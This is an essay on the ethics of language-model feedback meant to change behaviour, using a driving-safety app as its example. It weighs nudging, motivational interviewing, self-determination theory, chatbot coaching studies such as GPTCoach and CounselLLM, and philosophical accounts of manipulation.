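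Unsafe driving also endangers passengers and pedestrians. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2016) distinguishes steering people for their own benefit from steering them to prevent harm to others. He thinks harm to others can justify even legal mandates. So the usual objection to paternalism, that nobody should interfere with a choice for the chooser's own good, is weaker against feedback to a bus driver than it was against letters to smokers.

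Information alone may also not be enough where the law is weakly enforced. Reiter reports that drunk driving is common in Nigeria and often culturally accepted, even among bus drivers, and that enforcement is limited. A driver who expects never to pay the fine has little reason to care how large it is. He might care more about what could happen to his passengers or about a cheap way to get home, and a persuasive message can mention both.

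Instead of persuading drivers, the app could send only the daily Tips, which are closer to the education that the survey respondents wanted. The figure of 5,000 deaths is also less relevant than it looks, because Thompson and colleagues (2025) name speeding and drink-driving as behaviours behind those deaths, and the Reports leave out speeding. Accelerating more gently six times on Ikorodu Road might prevent very few deaths.

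Defenders of persuasion can answer that knowing the rules often isn't enough. The company drivers Etika and colleagues tested typically sped even though they intended to comply, so reminding them of the limit would probably not have helped. But this finding supports the practical advice in the Reports more than the appeals to attitude.

Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by sending plain reports to some drivers and persuasive ones to others. In the Nigerian study, unsafe events fell while drivers were getting feedback, but that feedback included both Tips and Reports and there was no control group, so the study can't settle it.

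### Is any wording neutral?

A designer who decides only to inform still has to choose words. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) base their defence of steering people on choices of this kind. In one of their examples, patients are far more likely to agree to a risky operation if they hear that 90 percent of those who have it are alive after five years than if they hear that 10 percent are dead. Both statements describe the same results, and a doctor who gives either one influences the decision.

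Sunstein and Thaler conclude that institutions should influence people in ways that make them better off, as long as people can easily choose otherwise. They call this libertarian paternalism because it aims to improve people's welfare without blocking any options.

They illustrate the position with a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever comes first in the line. The director could put first the food she thinks best for them, arrange the food at random, try to make them as obese as possible, or give them what they would have chosen on their own. They argue that hardly anyone would defend the random order or the obesity plan. The last option sounds respectful but is hard to carry out, because customers whose choices depend on the order of the food may have had no settled preference.

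A weekly driving report presents a similar choice. Suppose a driver braked smoothly at 34 junctions and hard at six. The report's designer could put the smooth stops first, put the hard ones first, or let chance decide. Few drivers would have an opinion about the order in advance. If the order affects how they drive next week, Sunstein and Thaler would say the designer should pick the one that helps drivers most.

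Critics objected that such steering threatens people's agency. Sunstein answers that people always make choices in surroundings that influence them, and that a nudge leaves them free to refuse. He compares nudges to a satellite navigation device, which directs its users to a place they already want to reach and doesn't penalise them for ignoring it. A driver can ignore a Report just as easily. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because the developers of Safe Drive Africa chose the goal for the driver.

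Sunstein also insists on judging nudges one at a time, since an objection to a default rule may not apply to a warning. He discusses a survey of 952 people in Sweden and the United States that supports the distinction. More than 80% in both countries accepted a message reminding taxpayers that paying tax is the right thing to do, but only 42.9% of the Americans accepted a rule that would make everyone an organ donor unless they opted out. Sunstein suspects that people dislike having their inertia or inattention used against them.

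Like the tax message, a Report has no effect unless the driver reads it and does something differently. But a single line sent to all taxpayers is milder than a weekly letter about one person's driving. Sunstein also grants that public approval doesn't settle the ethics.

### Unavoidable and intended influence

Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, separate several ideas in the claim that influence is unavoidable. Critics of nudging never denied that surroundings always affect choices. Paternalism is avoidable, because a cafeteria director could arrange the food for profit or at random. Critics object specifically to deliberate steering, because only deliberate steering makes one person's choice depend on another person's will.

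Hansen and Jespersen (2013) argue in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that a policymaker who intervenes to change behaviour takes on responsibilities that Sunstein and Thaler's argument doesn't address. They also doubt that people's freedom to choose otherwise does much to excuse policymakers, who use nudges exactly where people tend not to use that freedom well.

There are two replies to the charge about intention. Pedersen, in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices*, argues that choice architects contribute to other people's choices whatever they do, so they may consider which choices they are contributing to. Whether to contribute to a given behaviour is also often legitimately the architect's own decision, so making it doesn't impose their judgement on anyone else.

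Ivanković and Moles base their argument on what the person arranging the choices can predict. They imagine Carolyn, a cafeteria manager who knows what people will choose under every possible arrangement, including the one she would get by doing nothing. A customer who complains about her scheme has a weak case, because Carolyn can't avoid picking an arrangement whose effects she foresees. Ivanković and Moles see no moral difference between her and James, an equally knowledgeable manager who finds nearly the same layout already in place by accident and leaves it alone. But a customer has a fair complaint against Bill, a novice who understands the effect of only one arrangement, because he could have declined to use it.

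A designer who reads a few hundred of the model's messages, sees that they lavish praise on everyone, and still leaves tone out of the prompt is in James's position. Leaving the instruction out is as much a decision as putting one in. Ivanković and Moles also think their argument is stronger when somebody creates the surroundings from scratch, as the app does when it generates the weekly Report.

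However, most designers of feedback know less than Carolyn. Tailoring didn't make even the smoking letters more effective, although experts helped design them. A designer who hasn't tested a persuasive prompt is more like Bill, and drivers could reasonably ask why he used it on them. Testing would improve his position, although a trial predicts the average effect on a group better than the effect on any one driver.

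Ivanković and Moles also say their argument removes any special merit from leaving things as they are but doesn't favour any particular direction of influence. Nor does it make all influence equal. A report listing 34 smooth stops and six hard ones side by side still influences the driver through its order, but much less than fourteen sentences of praise, warning and advice. Sunstein (2015), in *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, thinks people should object to particular nudges rather than to nudging as such, and a critic can accept that and still object to the fourteen sentences.

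### Influence that others can inspect

A designer who builds a prompt on the TPB has written down how the message should work. Someone with the prompt and a finished Report can compare them sentence by sentence and find, for example, a line about inspiring others that, under the theory, should be about other people's expectations. It would be much harder to inspect a system that tries thousands of wordings and keeps whichever one reduces harsh braking most, because nobody would have recorded why that wording worked, and it might have worked by frightening people.

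This matters to the defence of nudging because its supporters make openness a condition. In *The Ethics of Nudging* (Verfassungsblog, 2015), Sunstein calls transparency and accountability indispensable safeguards. He accepts that manipulative interventions can be wrong, especially when people haven't consented to them.

Safe Drive Africa meets this condition only in part. Thompson and colleagues name the theory and the models, but they don't print the prompts or give dated model versions, so an update by OpenAI could change the Reports while the instructions stay the same. The Reports also apply the theory implicitly, so drivers see only friendly advice, although researchers can learn from the papers how the message should work.

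Hansen and Jespersen regard the difference between transparent and non-transparent nudges as central to deciding which uses are manipulative. Thaler and Sunstein use John Rawls's publicity principle as a safeguard, which rules out policies that a government would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. Hansen and Jespersen don't think this is enough. For example, the developers of a driving app could meet this standard by defending their Reports at a conference that none of their drivers attended.

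The developers could easily remedy this by publishing the prompt and adding a sentence to each Report explaining that it aims to encourage gentler driving and that a language model chose the wording. Some critics of nudging suspect that the techniques work best when people don't notice them. If the Reports work by giving drivers good reasons, the added sentence shouldn't make them much less effective, and the developers could test this in a trial.

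### Giving drivers reasons

Hansen and Jespersen argue that nudges always act on automatic behaviour and only sometimes on deliberate choice. A phone that silences itself in a moving car works even on a driver who has never thought about texting, whereas a message designed with the TPB has to change his beliefs.

The best argument that this kind of persuasion respects the driver's autonomy is that its influence depends on his judgement. If he learned that gentle acceleration saves no fuel, a message about fuel should stop influencing him, whereas a default that silences his phone would still work whatever he learned about texting.

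Appeals to what other people do can also give reasons. Sunstein discusses an argument by Michiru Nagatsu about "Don't Mess With Texas", a successful campaign against littering. Some people will cooperate if they expect enough others to do the same, and the campaign may have worked by creating that expectation. Similarly, a driver may refuse to leave a gap in traffic because he expects others to cut in. If most drivers on his route do leave a gap, telling him so would give him a reason to try it.

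The theory doesn't guarantee any of this, though. Its formula for attitude includes how strongly a person holds a belief, but not whether the belief is true. A designer who wanted only the highest attitude score would therefore choose a false claim that gentle driving halves fuel bills over a true claim about a small saving, provided drivers would believe it.

Selective use of facts is a subtler problem, because every sentence can be true. The invented driver in the previous section thought gentle braking made him late. A message that mentions fuel and children but not journey time gives him real reasons to brake gently and none against. The philosopher Chris Mills calls selective framing an epistemic threat to autonomy, meaning that it threatens a person's ability to reason from a fair picture of the facts. Mills nevertheless thinks that nudges can support autonomy if they help people pursue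 their own goals, are easy to refuse, and are used openly by their designer. Sunstein also discusses Mills's essay and finds this argument broadly convincing.

Supporters of persuasion could reply that doctors and driving instructors also select what to tell people, and that nobody can list every consideration in 260 words. But leaving out a fact matters when it might change the person's decision. For a bus driver whose income depends on how many trips he completes in a day, the extra time is probably such a fact. A designer could require the model to include the main drawback whenever the app has evidence of one, for example "Pulling away gently may add a minute or two to this route." Some drivers who read that would carry on as before, and those who changed would do so knowing the drawback.

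## The case for supporting goals the person already has

A designer who chooses the reasons in a message may leave out one that matters to the driver, so the app could ask the driver instead. A bus driver who hurries because he is paid per trip may also have reasons to drive gently, such as a bad back or an owner who takes repairs out of his pay. Some psychologists and designers think a model should build on reasons like these and leave the decision to the person, rather than argue for a target set by an insurer, employer or developer.

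This view draws on motivational interviewing, a counselling method, and on self-determination theory, a theory of motivation. Both are much older than language models.

### Letting people make their own case

The American psychologist William Miller described motivational interviewing in 1983 after working with problem drinkers, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. The method starts from ambivalence, since someone who drinks too much often sees reasons both to stop and to carry on. If a counsellor argues for stopping, the client may defend drinking, for example by saying it helps them sleep. The US treatment guideline *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019) therefore treats resistance as an expression of ambivalence, not a trait of the client.

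In motivational interviewing, counsellors try to get clients to argue for change themselves. According to *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown*, the method's central hypothesis is that people are more likely to be persuaded by what they hear themselves say. Counsellors ask open questions, affirm the client's strengths, reflect back what the client has said, and summarise. They listen for "change talk", such as "I want to cut back on using marijuana", and for "sustain talk", which defends the habit.

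Suppose a driver says, "I know I brake late, but the cars behind me are always in a hurry." A persuader would explain that impatient traffic is a reason to brake earlier. A counsellor might answer, "You'd like to brake earlier, and you feel pushed from behind," and then ask how braking earlier would make things better. The driver might mention a daughter who gets carsick, a reason no phone sensor could have recorded.

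The method's results with human counsellors are mixed. In *Meeting in the middle*, Miller and Rollnick (2012) counted more than 200 randomised trials, with benefits across many health problems but also many negative results, including some of their own. They said the inconsistency puzzled them. A weekly report is also further from the method than a chatbot is, because it gives drivers no chance to say anything that could be reflected back to them.

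### Acting for reasons of one's own

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory holds that people function best when they satisfy three needs: autonomy (acting willingly), competence (feeling capable) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). The theory distinguishes autonomous motivation, which people have when they enjoy an activity or value what it brings, from controlled motivation. The developers of *I Move*, a computer-tailored exercise programme, explain that rewards, punishments and guilt produce controlled motivation. Deci and Ryan expect changes that people make willingly to last longer.

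The Theory of Planned Behaviour (TPB) doesn't distinguish between intentions that come from a person's own goals and intentions that come from pressure. If a van driver's boss keeps telling him to brake gently, the pressure counts towards subjective norm and can strengthen his intention to do so. In self-determination theory, the same pressure makes his motivation more controlled, so he may go back to braking hard when he changes jobs.

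As Deci and Ryan (2012) point out in *Self-determination theory in health care and its relations to motivational interviewing*, a person can freely choose to rely on someone else's guidance, so autonomy in this sense differs from independence and is compatible with receiving advice. In their sample wording, a doctor recommends giving up smoking, acknowledges that tobacco can help the patient feel better and that quitting is hard, and promises to respect either decision. They add that the doctor has to mean it. An autonomy-supportive style also favours "may" and "could" over "should" and "must", according to *A randomized controlled trial to evaluate self-determination theory for exercise adherence*.

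Kind wording can still be controlling. Deci and Ryan count approval that depends on good behaviour as a subtle form of pressure, so a report that is warm after a smooth week and cool after a rough one could put that pressure on the reader.

### One sentence in two styles

For the driver who brakes late at the roundabout, a persuasive sentence might be:

> "Braking late at the Mill Road roundabout wastes fuel and puts the driver behind you at risk, so start slowing at the petrol station tomorrow."

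An autonomy-supportive version could be:

> "You said you'd like your daughter to feel less carsick. You braked hard six times this week, four of them at the Mill Road roundabout. Starting to slow down at the petrol station could help, if you'd like to try it."

Both versions recommend the same action. The persuasive sentence gives reasons the designer chose and ends with an instruction. The other uses a reason the driver gave and makes the suggestion easy to decline.

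To produce the second style, the app has to ask drivers what they want and put their answers in the prompt. Softer verbs aren't enough, because "You may want to consider saving fuel by slowing earlier" is still the designer's argument if the driver has never mentioned fuel. The driver profile in the UK app's prompt doesn't include goals.

When feedback says "if you'd like to try it", the driver must also be free to decline. If he says he wouldn't like to and the same suggestion still arrives every week for a year, the feedback is pressuring him despite its polite wording.

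### Boosting skills

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff propose "boosts" as an alternative to nudges. A boost improves people's ability to make their own decisions. For example, patients are more willing to have an operation when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate. A doctor using a nudge would choose the wording that leads to the better decision, while a doctor using a boost would teach patients to work out one rate from the other. The effect of a boost should persist after the intervention, because the person keeps the skill. Boosts also need people's cooperation, so they are hard to use secretly.

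A driving app could teach the two-second rule, in which the driver watches the car ahead pass a lamp post and counts the seconds until reaching it. Before showing drivers how many times they braked hard, it could also ask them to guess, so that they learn to notice hard braking. The prompt might instruct the model to explain one way of judging distance without a phone, and to stop mentioning it once the driver has learned it.

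A boost teaches drivers a skill, which fits their need for competence and is useful whatever their goals are. But learning takes effort, so a boost does little for drivers who aren't interested, whereas a phone that silences itself works on them anyway. Someone also still has to choose which skill to teach, and a driver who gets better at judging distances could use that skill to brake later.

### GPTCoach

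For *GPTCoach*, Jörke, Vainio and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals and 10 potential clients to find out how a model could coach people to exercise. The professionals said they avoided handing out solutions, and one compared the job to sitting in the passenger seat. The researchers then built a chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4 to hold the first conversation of an established coaching programme.

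A single prompt didn't work well, because the model kept giving advice nobody had asked for. The researchers therefore split each reply into several calls to the model:

1. One call decides whether the conversation has finished its current topic, such as past experience, obstacles, motivation or goals.
2. Another picks one of 11 counselling strategies, including asking a question, reflecting, affirming, and advising with permission.
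3. A third writes the reply using that strategy.
4. A last check decides whether to bring in data from the person's phone or watch.

For the goal-setting stage, the prompt has the model ask whether a goal is realistic but adds "don't tell the client what to do".

Sixteen people each had one conversation with GPTCoach that used three months of their activity data. Three trained coders labelled the chatbot's replies in each transcript with a standard scheme for judging motivational interviewing, and the shares below combine their labels.

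| What the chatbot did | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| Asked a question | 32.9% |
| Gave information | 31.1% |
| Affirmed the client | 13.6% |
| Persuaded without permission | 6.7% |
| Sought collaboration | 6.6% |
| Persuaded with permission | 4.6% |
| Reflected what the client said | 4.2% |
| Emphasised the client's autonomy | 0.3% |
| Confronted the client | 0% |

Jörke and colleagues report that 93% of the labels were consistent with motivational interviewing or neutral, but nearly a third of the labels were for giving information, which the scheme treats as neutral. Reflection, which motivational interviewing depends on, was rare, and the coders applied the autonomy label only six times in 2,076. One experienced coder compared GPTCoach to a counsellor in training. When clients said something in favour of change, the chatbot tended to encourage or advise them instead of asking them to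 say more. Its messages were also two to three times as long as theirs.

The extra calls reduced persuasion. The researchers paired the opening of each conversation with each of ten invented obstacles, such as having no time, and had both GPTCoach and GPT-4 with only the general system prompt reply to all 160 combinations. A coder who didn't know which system had written each reply found persuasion without permission in 43.1% of GPT-4's replies and 8.1% of GPTCoach's. GPTCoach asked a question in 98.1% of its replies, compared with 20.0% for GPT-4. The test covered only the start of a conversation, when GPTCoach's prompts have it ask about the past. In the full conversations, most of the persuasion came later, when the topic turned to advice.

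Some of that persuasion may come from the prompts. For the advice stage, they list common obstacles with a counterargument for each. The counterargument for lack of time is "Inactive people have as much free time as those who exercise," which a skilled counsellor would be unlikely to say to a tired parent.

The clients rated the chatbot 4.8 out of 5 for making them feel supported and mostly disagreed that it gave unsolicited advice. Several still wanted firmer direction, and one asked for a "taskmaster" but said kindness would be better after a bad week. Deci and Ryan could accept a taskmaster if the client had chosen one. The single sessions couldn't show whether anyone exercised more. The same group examined that later in a trial of an app called Bloom.

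Newer models follow the method more closely. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026), models wrote alternative replies for 34 real sessions between an addiction psychiatrist and patients. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, ranked first in 26 of the sessions and the psychiatrist in seven. The scoring partly explains this, because it gives credit for complex reflections but not for a well-timed "yeah". The psychiatrist's median reply was seven words long, while the medians for the three models tested ranged from 27 to about 46. In a separate test on practice transcripts, most of the ten models seldom affirmed clients, emphasised their autonomy or sought collaboration. Jha and colleagues call such remarks the spirit of the method.

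### CounselLLM

*Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (Bak, Quan and colleagues, 2025) describes CounselLLM, a chatbot for people who know they eat badly but haven't decided to change. It combines motivational interviewing with the stages-of-change model, the theory behind the unsuccessful STOP letters to smokers, which places such people in the "contemplation" stage. In *Ten things that motivational interviewing is not*, Miller and Rollnick write that they never based their method on the stages model and that counsellors needn't assign anyone to a stage. CounselLLM avoids STOP's problem of sorting people into stages because it is only for people in contemplation.

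The researchers used Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and changed only its prompt. The prompt gives the model a counsellor persona, background on diet and both theories, and 20 excerpts from real counselling sessions. In the excerpts, counsellors help clients compare their eating with the kind of person they want to be, and consider how they think and feel about themselves with and without the unhealthy habit.

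The researchers tested which parts of the prompt mattered by giving 27 invented descriptions of ambivalent eaters to five versions of the model. Among other things, they counted remarks that invited the person to think of themselves as a healthy eater.

| Version of the prompt | Average remarks per reply |
|---|---|
| No additions | 0.52 |
| Persona | 0.22 |
| Persona, counselling method and diet | 0.26 |
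| The same, plus the stages model | 0.37 |
| The same, plus the 20 excerpts | 1.52 |

Explaining the theory to the model had little effect, and most of the difference came from the examples. The researchers had picked excerpts that contained the kinds of remark they were counting, so this is partly a test of imitation. Still, it suggests that designers who want a particular counselling style should show the model samples of it. The full version asked about as many open questions as the two human counsellors it was compared with and reflected about as often, but it gave more affirmations and said more about the person's present bad habits.

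The researchers then recruited 26 adults who meant to improve their diet within six months but not within the next 30 days. Each person spent about ten minutes with CounselLLM and about ten with an unmodified Llama 3, in varying order and on different dietary concerns. Before and after each conversation, they rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to change immediately.

Intentions rose after conversations with both chatbots, and more after CounselLLM (p < 0.001). The researchers found no significant difference between the two chatbots in people's knowledge or in their perceptions of the risks of a poor diet, the benefits of changing or the barriers to it. They argue that contemplators already know the risks, so a chatbot can strengthen their intention without teaching them anything. That would support working with reasons people already have.

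The conversations fit this account. In the final third of the conversations, people talking to the unmodified model made 20 statements defending their habits, while those talking to CounselLLM made none and made 19 statements committing to change.

The results don't show that drawing out people's reasons works better than arguing, though, because the comparison chatbot wasn't a skilled persuader. People complained about its long, technical paragraphs and lack of follow-up questions, so CounselLLM may have done better simply because it was more pleasant to talk to. The researchers had also explained the study's aims and watched each conversation through a shared screen, which could have encouraged people to report stronger intentions. With so few participants, the study could have missed modest changes in perceptions. One perception, how vulnerable people felt to the effects of a poor diet,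 did differ between the chatbots before the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The researchers didn't check what anyone ate afterwards.

### People who don't want to change

Both chatbots were tested on people who were already interested in changing. Fifteen of GPTCoach's 16 clients wanted to be more active, and CounselLLM's study excluded anyone with no plans to change. Supporting existing goals is harder with a driver who enjoys speeding and has never had an accident.

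Supporters can reply that people who reject change often have some reason to change that nobody has asked about. The review of brief alcohol interventions describes a study of 54 recorded sessions with homeless adolescents who used alcohol or drugs and weren't seeking treatment. Those who voiced reasons for change had reduced their drug use more a month later. Those who said they didn't want to or couldn't change were less likely to be abstinent one and three months later. But the statements may only have shown which adolescents were going to change anyway.

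Deci and Ryan also say that supporting autonomy doesn't mean letting patients do whatever they want. They think a doctor should explain the risks of smoking calmly, without trying to frighten the patient. If a patient doesn't want to hear about the risks, the doctor should take an interest in why.

The promise to respect either decision suits a smoker better than a bus driver who drinks before work. An app that promised to respect the driver's choice would be either lying or condoning something that could kill his passengers.

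The best available answer is to fix the limit but let the driver choose how to keep it. A message could say, "Driving after drinking is illegal and puts your passengers in danger. Which way of getting home on Friday would suit you?" The driver can choose a taxi, a lift from a cousin or a spare bed, but not driving drunk. Other people have still set the goal, so the case for supporting goals the person already has can't cover dangerous behaviour by itself. It is more convincing for the roundabout, where an ordinary driver probably has his own reason to brake earlier.

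### Steering with questions

Asking people for their own reasons can also steer them. *Mindful Climate Action* describes how a therapist using the method encourages clients who talk about changing and gently redirects those who resist. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* reports how much a question can shape the answer, based on 66 sessions with people with schizophrenia. After a question about not taking their medication, patients argued against taking it 58% of the time and for it 8% of the time. After a question that covered both sides, the figures were 19% and 36%.

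A chatbot that asks only about the benefits of change will collect a one-sided list of reasons. If people are persuaded by what they hear themselves say, that list may persuade the person who made it. This is selective framing, and it may be harder to notice because every reason is the person's own. GPTCoach's prompts cover the benefits of exercise and the obstacles to it, but never tell the model to ask what the client likes about being inactive.

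CounselLLM steers people more openly. Its persona has instructions to encourage people to think about the harm their habits do. Bak and colleagues call the resulting prompts "necessary nudges" and expect some of them to cause distress and create a sense of urgency. One participant felt uncomfortable when the chatbot asked how a "sugar addiction" fitted the kind of person they wanted to be, but said the question had pushed them to take the problem more seriously.

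Miller and a colleague proposed in 2009 that motivational interviewing works mainly through change talk, in which clients talk about changing, and that more of it is better. Deci and Ryan object that clients can also talk about changing because they feel they ought to, or because their families are pressing them. A counsellor who pushes for more of that talk adds to the pressure.

Miller and Rollnick answer the general charge by saying that motivational interviewing depends on the client's own will. *Ten things that motivational interviewing is not* lists tricking people into doing what the counsellor wants as one of the ten. On their account, a counsellor can strengthen a motive the client already has but can't create one. Their textbook also advises counsellors to stay neutral and explore both sides evenly when they have no good reason to favour one outcome.

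These replies are reasonable for a counsellor who hears every objection, but a chatbot with a fixed list of questions may give people no chance to object. The evidence on change talk also gives designers little reason to seek declarations of commitment. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* found that, in a trial of counselling for harmful drinking in Goa, India, less talk against change mattered more for later drinking than extra talk in favour of it. A chatbot could reduce talk against change by not provoking it, as Miller and Rollnick recommend, or by changing the subject whenever someone objects, which would hide the objection without answering it.

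A driving app could handle this by asking a two-sided question when a driver signs up, such as "What would be good about braking earlier on your usual route, and what would be annoying about it?" It could store both answers and give them to the model. If a driver says that other cars cut in whenever he leaves a gap, the next report should deal with that problem before it mentions his daughter's carsickness again.

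## The case against persuasion by AI feedback

Even when a message uses the driver's own reasons, its purpose is to change how he drives. Critics think this purpose needs more justification than designers usually give, and that some common ways of pursuing it are wrong. Most of their arguments come from philosophers' debates about nudging and manipulation that long predate language models. They apply to AI feedback because a written report usually influences people through its order, tone and timing as well as its reasoning.

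Few critics object to all influence. Some influence is unavoidable, as supporters of persuasion point out, so the dispute is mostly about which kinds respect the reader.

### Control over one's own choices

In a 2010 essay on nudging, which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch distinguish freedom, which depends on the options a person has, from autonomy, which they describe as people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. When a nudge pushes people other than by giving them reasons, they keep their options, but their actions partly reflect the designer's tactics instead of their own judgement.

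Hausman and Welch's best example compares a seat-belt law with a hidden message. The law threatens drivers with punishment, but a driver who resents it still decides to put the belt on. If the government had television programmes flash "Brush your teeth!" too briefly for viewers to notice, and this worked, the message would punish nobody, but a viewer who brushed his teeth because of it would have less control over his choice than the driver. They think the message could be the greater threat to liberty in a broad sense. They also consider it disrespectful for a government to steer citizens by means other than rational persuasion. Gingerich (2015) reports a similar complaint from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who finds "an element of insult" in Sunstein's case for nudging.

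In *The Ethics of Nudge* (2008), the philosopher Luc Bovens illustrates what people lose control over with car buyers who add an expensive radio to a new car but would never pay that much for the same radio a day later. When someone points this out, they usually try to be more consistent, which suggests that they were following a rule they don't accept. Many nudges rely on such patterns, and Bovens says these nudges "typically work better in the dark".

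His point suggests testing whether a sentence of feedback would still work if the driver knew why it was there. "Hard braking gives the car behind less time to stop" would pass. A report that opens with whichever figure improved might not, because a driver who knew how that figure was chosen would read the rest before feeling pleased.

The objection still allows many kinds of written feedback. Hausman and Welch accept unavoidable shaping of choices, and nudges such as cooling-off periods that counteract a weakness without favouring any option. They also admit that reasons never work alone, since a persuader may succeed because of a soft smile or an air of authority. They focus on the persuader's aim, and see a large difference between offering facts and valid arguments and taking advantage of someone's inattention. Bovens likewise doesn't count a campaign as a nudge if it informs people or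 makes existing reasons more vivid, as when pictures of domestic abuse lead a violent husband to seek help. A campaign becomes partly a nudge when its designers choose a frame for its known effect.

Supporters of persuasion could also reply that late braking is usually a habit, so a nudge doesn't override any real decision. But calling the habit a flaw requires a standard for judging it, as Hausman (2022) points out in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*. Safety provides one when late braking endangers other people, but when only the driver's fuel and two minutes of his time are at stake, the designer needs to know which the driver values more.

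### Influence the driver can't see

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. According to Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, they mean influence that the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of by trying. It usually exploits a weakness, such as a bias or an anxiety, and they worry more the more closely it targets one individual.

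Their account covers influence that involves no false statement. In one of their cases, a woman plans to spend the evening drinking. Her friends know she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, and she decides not to drink. Every article may be accurate, and she may be better off, but she doesn't know that her friends arranged what she read.

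Suppose a driving app learned that a driver is most anxious on Sunday nights and started sending his report then, because anxious drivers follow advice more often. He would see an ordinary report with correct figures. If he later found out how the app chose the time, he might reasonably feel that it had exploited his anxiety, even though he could have ignored every message.

Klenk, a philosopher of technology at Delft, thinks manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. He uses an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Many people would say he manipulated her, even though he hid nothing. Those who think manipulation must be hidden answer that she knew about the pressure and could weigh it like any other consideration. They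 would call it coercion if she couldn't resist it, and otherwise they would say she acted on a bad reason.

Klenk also objects that the account makes manipulation depend on the victim. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, then on this account no manipulation occurred, whatever the salesman intended. A government that accepted this might teach the public to spot tricks but do nothing about the people who use them. Defenders could avoid much of this problem by counting attempts as well as successes, though Klenk notes that Susser and his colleagues explicitly require success.

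Hidden influence may not reduce autonomy even when it works. Klenk and a co-author argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers need evidence to claim that a manipulative technology reduces autonomy. For example, the driver who gets his report on Sunday nights might learn about the timing and ask the app to keep it.

Two rival accounts of manipulation don't require the influence to be hidden. According to the philosopher Robert Noggle, a manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they ideally should be. Beliefs should be true, desires should be for things the person has reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. The father's guilt trip counts as manipulation if he makes his daughter feel guiltier than he thinks she should. Barnhill accepts most of this but judges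 the ideals by the daughter's actual interests rather than her father's beliefs. The political philosopher Martin Wilkinson defines manipulation as deliberate influence that perverts the way a person makes choices, so nobody can manipulate by accident.

### Messages that keep adjusting

Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria puts the same food first for every customer, but a digital service can arrange the options differently for each person, watch what they do, and rearrange the options the next day. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls this "hypernudging". She points out that such systems also learn from the behaviour of their other users, so they may act on a pattern that the person has never noticed in themselves.

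Companies already choose wording this way. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (Agrawal, 2026) surveys phone notifications written by language models and describes a shopping service whose model writes messages that stress urgency, value, novelty or what other people are buying, depending on the customer's group and past responses. The service reported that clicks rose 12.5% and purchases 8.3%. Another system, PushGen, writes several versions of a message and ranks them partly by how many clicks it predicts for each.

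Agrawal warns that such gains often come partly from better targeting or timing. In a comparison at the delivery company DoorDash that changed only the wording, engagement rose by 1.8%. That is a small effect, and getting people to click on a food advert is much easier than getting them to change how they drive. So the objection can't depend only on how powerful these systems are.

Bovens offers a better reason to treat them differently from fixed nudges. He distinguishes knowing that an organisation uses a certain kind of influence from being able to recognise each instance of it. If a government announced that it used subliminal images, television viewers still could not tell which programmes contained them. In the cafeteria, a watchful customer can see that the fruit comes first and guess why. Bovens thinks it is enough that anyone who wants to can check, even if few customers notice.

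A continually updated message is harder to check. Suppose a driving app sends one driver embarrassing messages because they have made him slow down, and praises other drivers because they respond to praise. He might know from the terms of service that the app personalises its wording, but to discover that it uses embarrassment on him, he would need to compare his past messages with other drivers' messages. By Bovens's test, this is closer to the subliminal image than to the cafeteria, although Bovens wrote before such systems were common.

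Adapting feedback to the individual isn't wrong in itself. A good driving instructor does it, usually to find an explanation the pupil understands, and the pupil can ask why the instructor has changed approach. An app that tracked which explanations drivers understood would be doing something similar. But an app that kept whatever wording was followed by fewer hard stops could end up frightening nervous drivers and flattering vain ones, without its developers choosing to do either. Safe Drive Africa is far from doing this, because every driver's Report comes from the same instructions.

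### Words chosen because they work

Klenk proposes defining manipulation as careless influence, to cover both the open guilt trip and the hidden push. On this definition, a manipulator chooses a method to get someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method shows that person any reasons they may have to do so.

Under the second condition, a salesman is manipulative if he would have used the same pitch whether or not it helped the buyer see her good reasons to want a car, even if he knows and cares about those reasons. Similarly, a road-safety designer who chooses a sentence only because it reduces hard braking can still count as a manipulator, even if the designer sincerely believes that gentle braking is good for drivers. Klenk applies this condition to paternalists who could explain themselves but pick a more effective method.

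Sunstein considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Klenk replies that an influence can avoid being manipulative without engaging conscious reasoning, because people often have good reasons to act without reflecting. For example, a collision alarm gets a driver to brake before he can think, but it does so by alerting him to the car ahead, which is a good reason to brake.

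Klenk tests an app by asking whether its designers would have sent a message even if it hadn't shown users any reason to do what the designers wanted. He applies this to the meditation app Headspace, where reminders are manipulative if they were chosen to keep people using the app, whatever they get out of it, but not if they were chosen because they show people a reason to meditate. Because the test depends on how designers chose the message, two apps could send identical reminders and only one of them be manipulative.

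An obvious problem with Klenk's account is that it makes manipulation very common. Most advertising would count, and so would distracting a toddler to get her shoes on. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, and he suspects it is often permissible with young children. His account is therefore a weaker case against persuasion than it first appears, because whether a report is manipulative in his sense doesn't settle whether a developer should send it, particularly if it prevents crashes.

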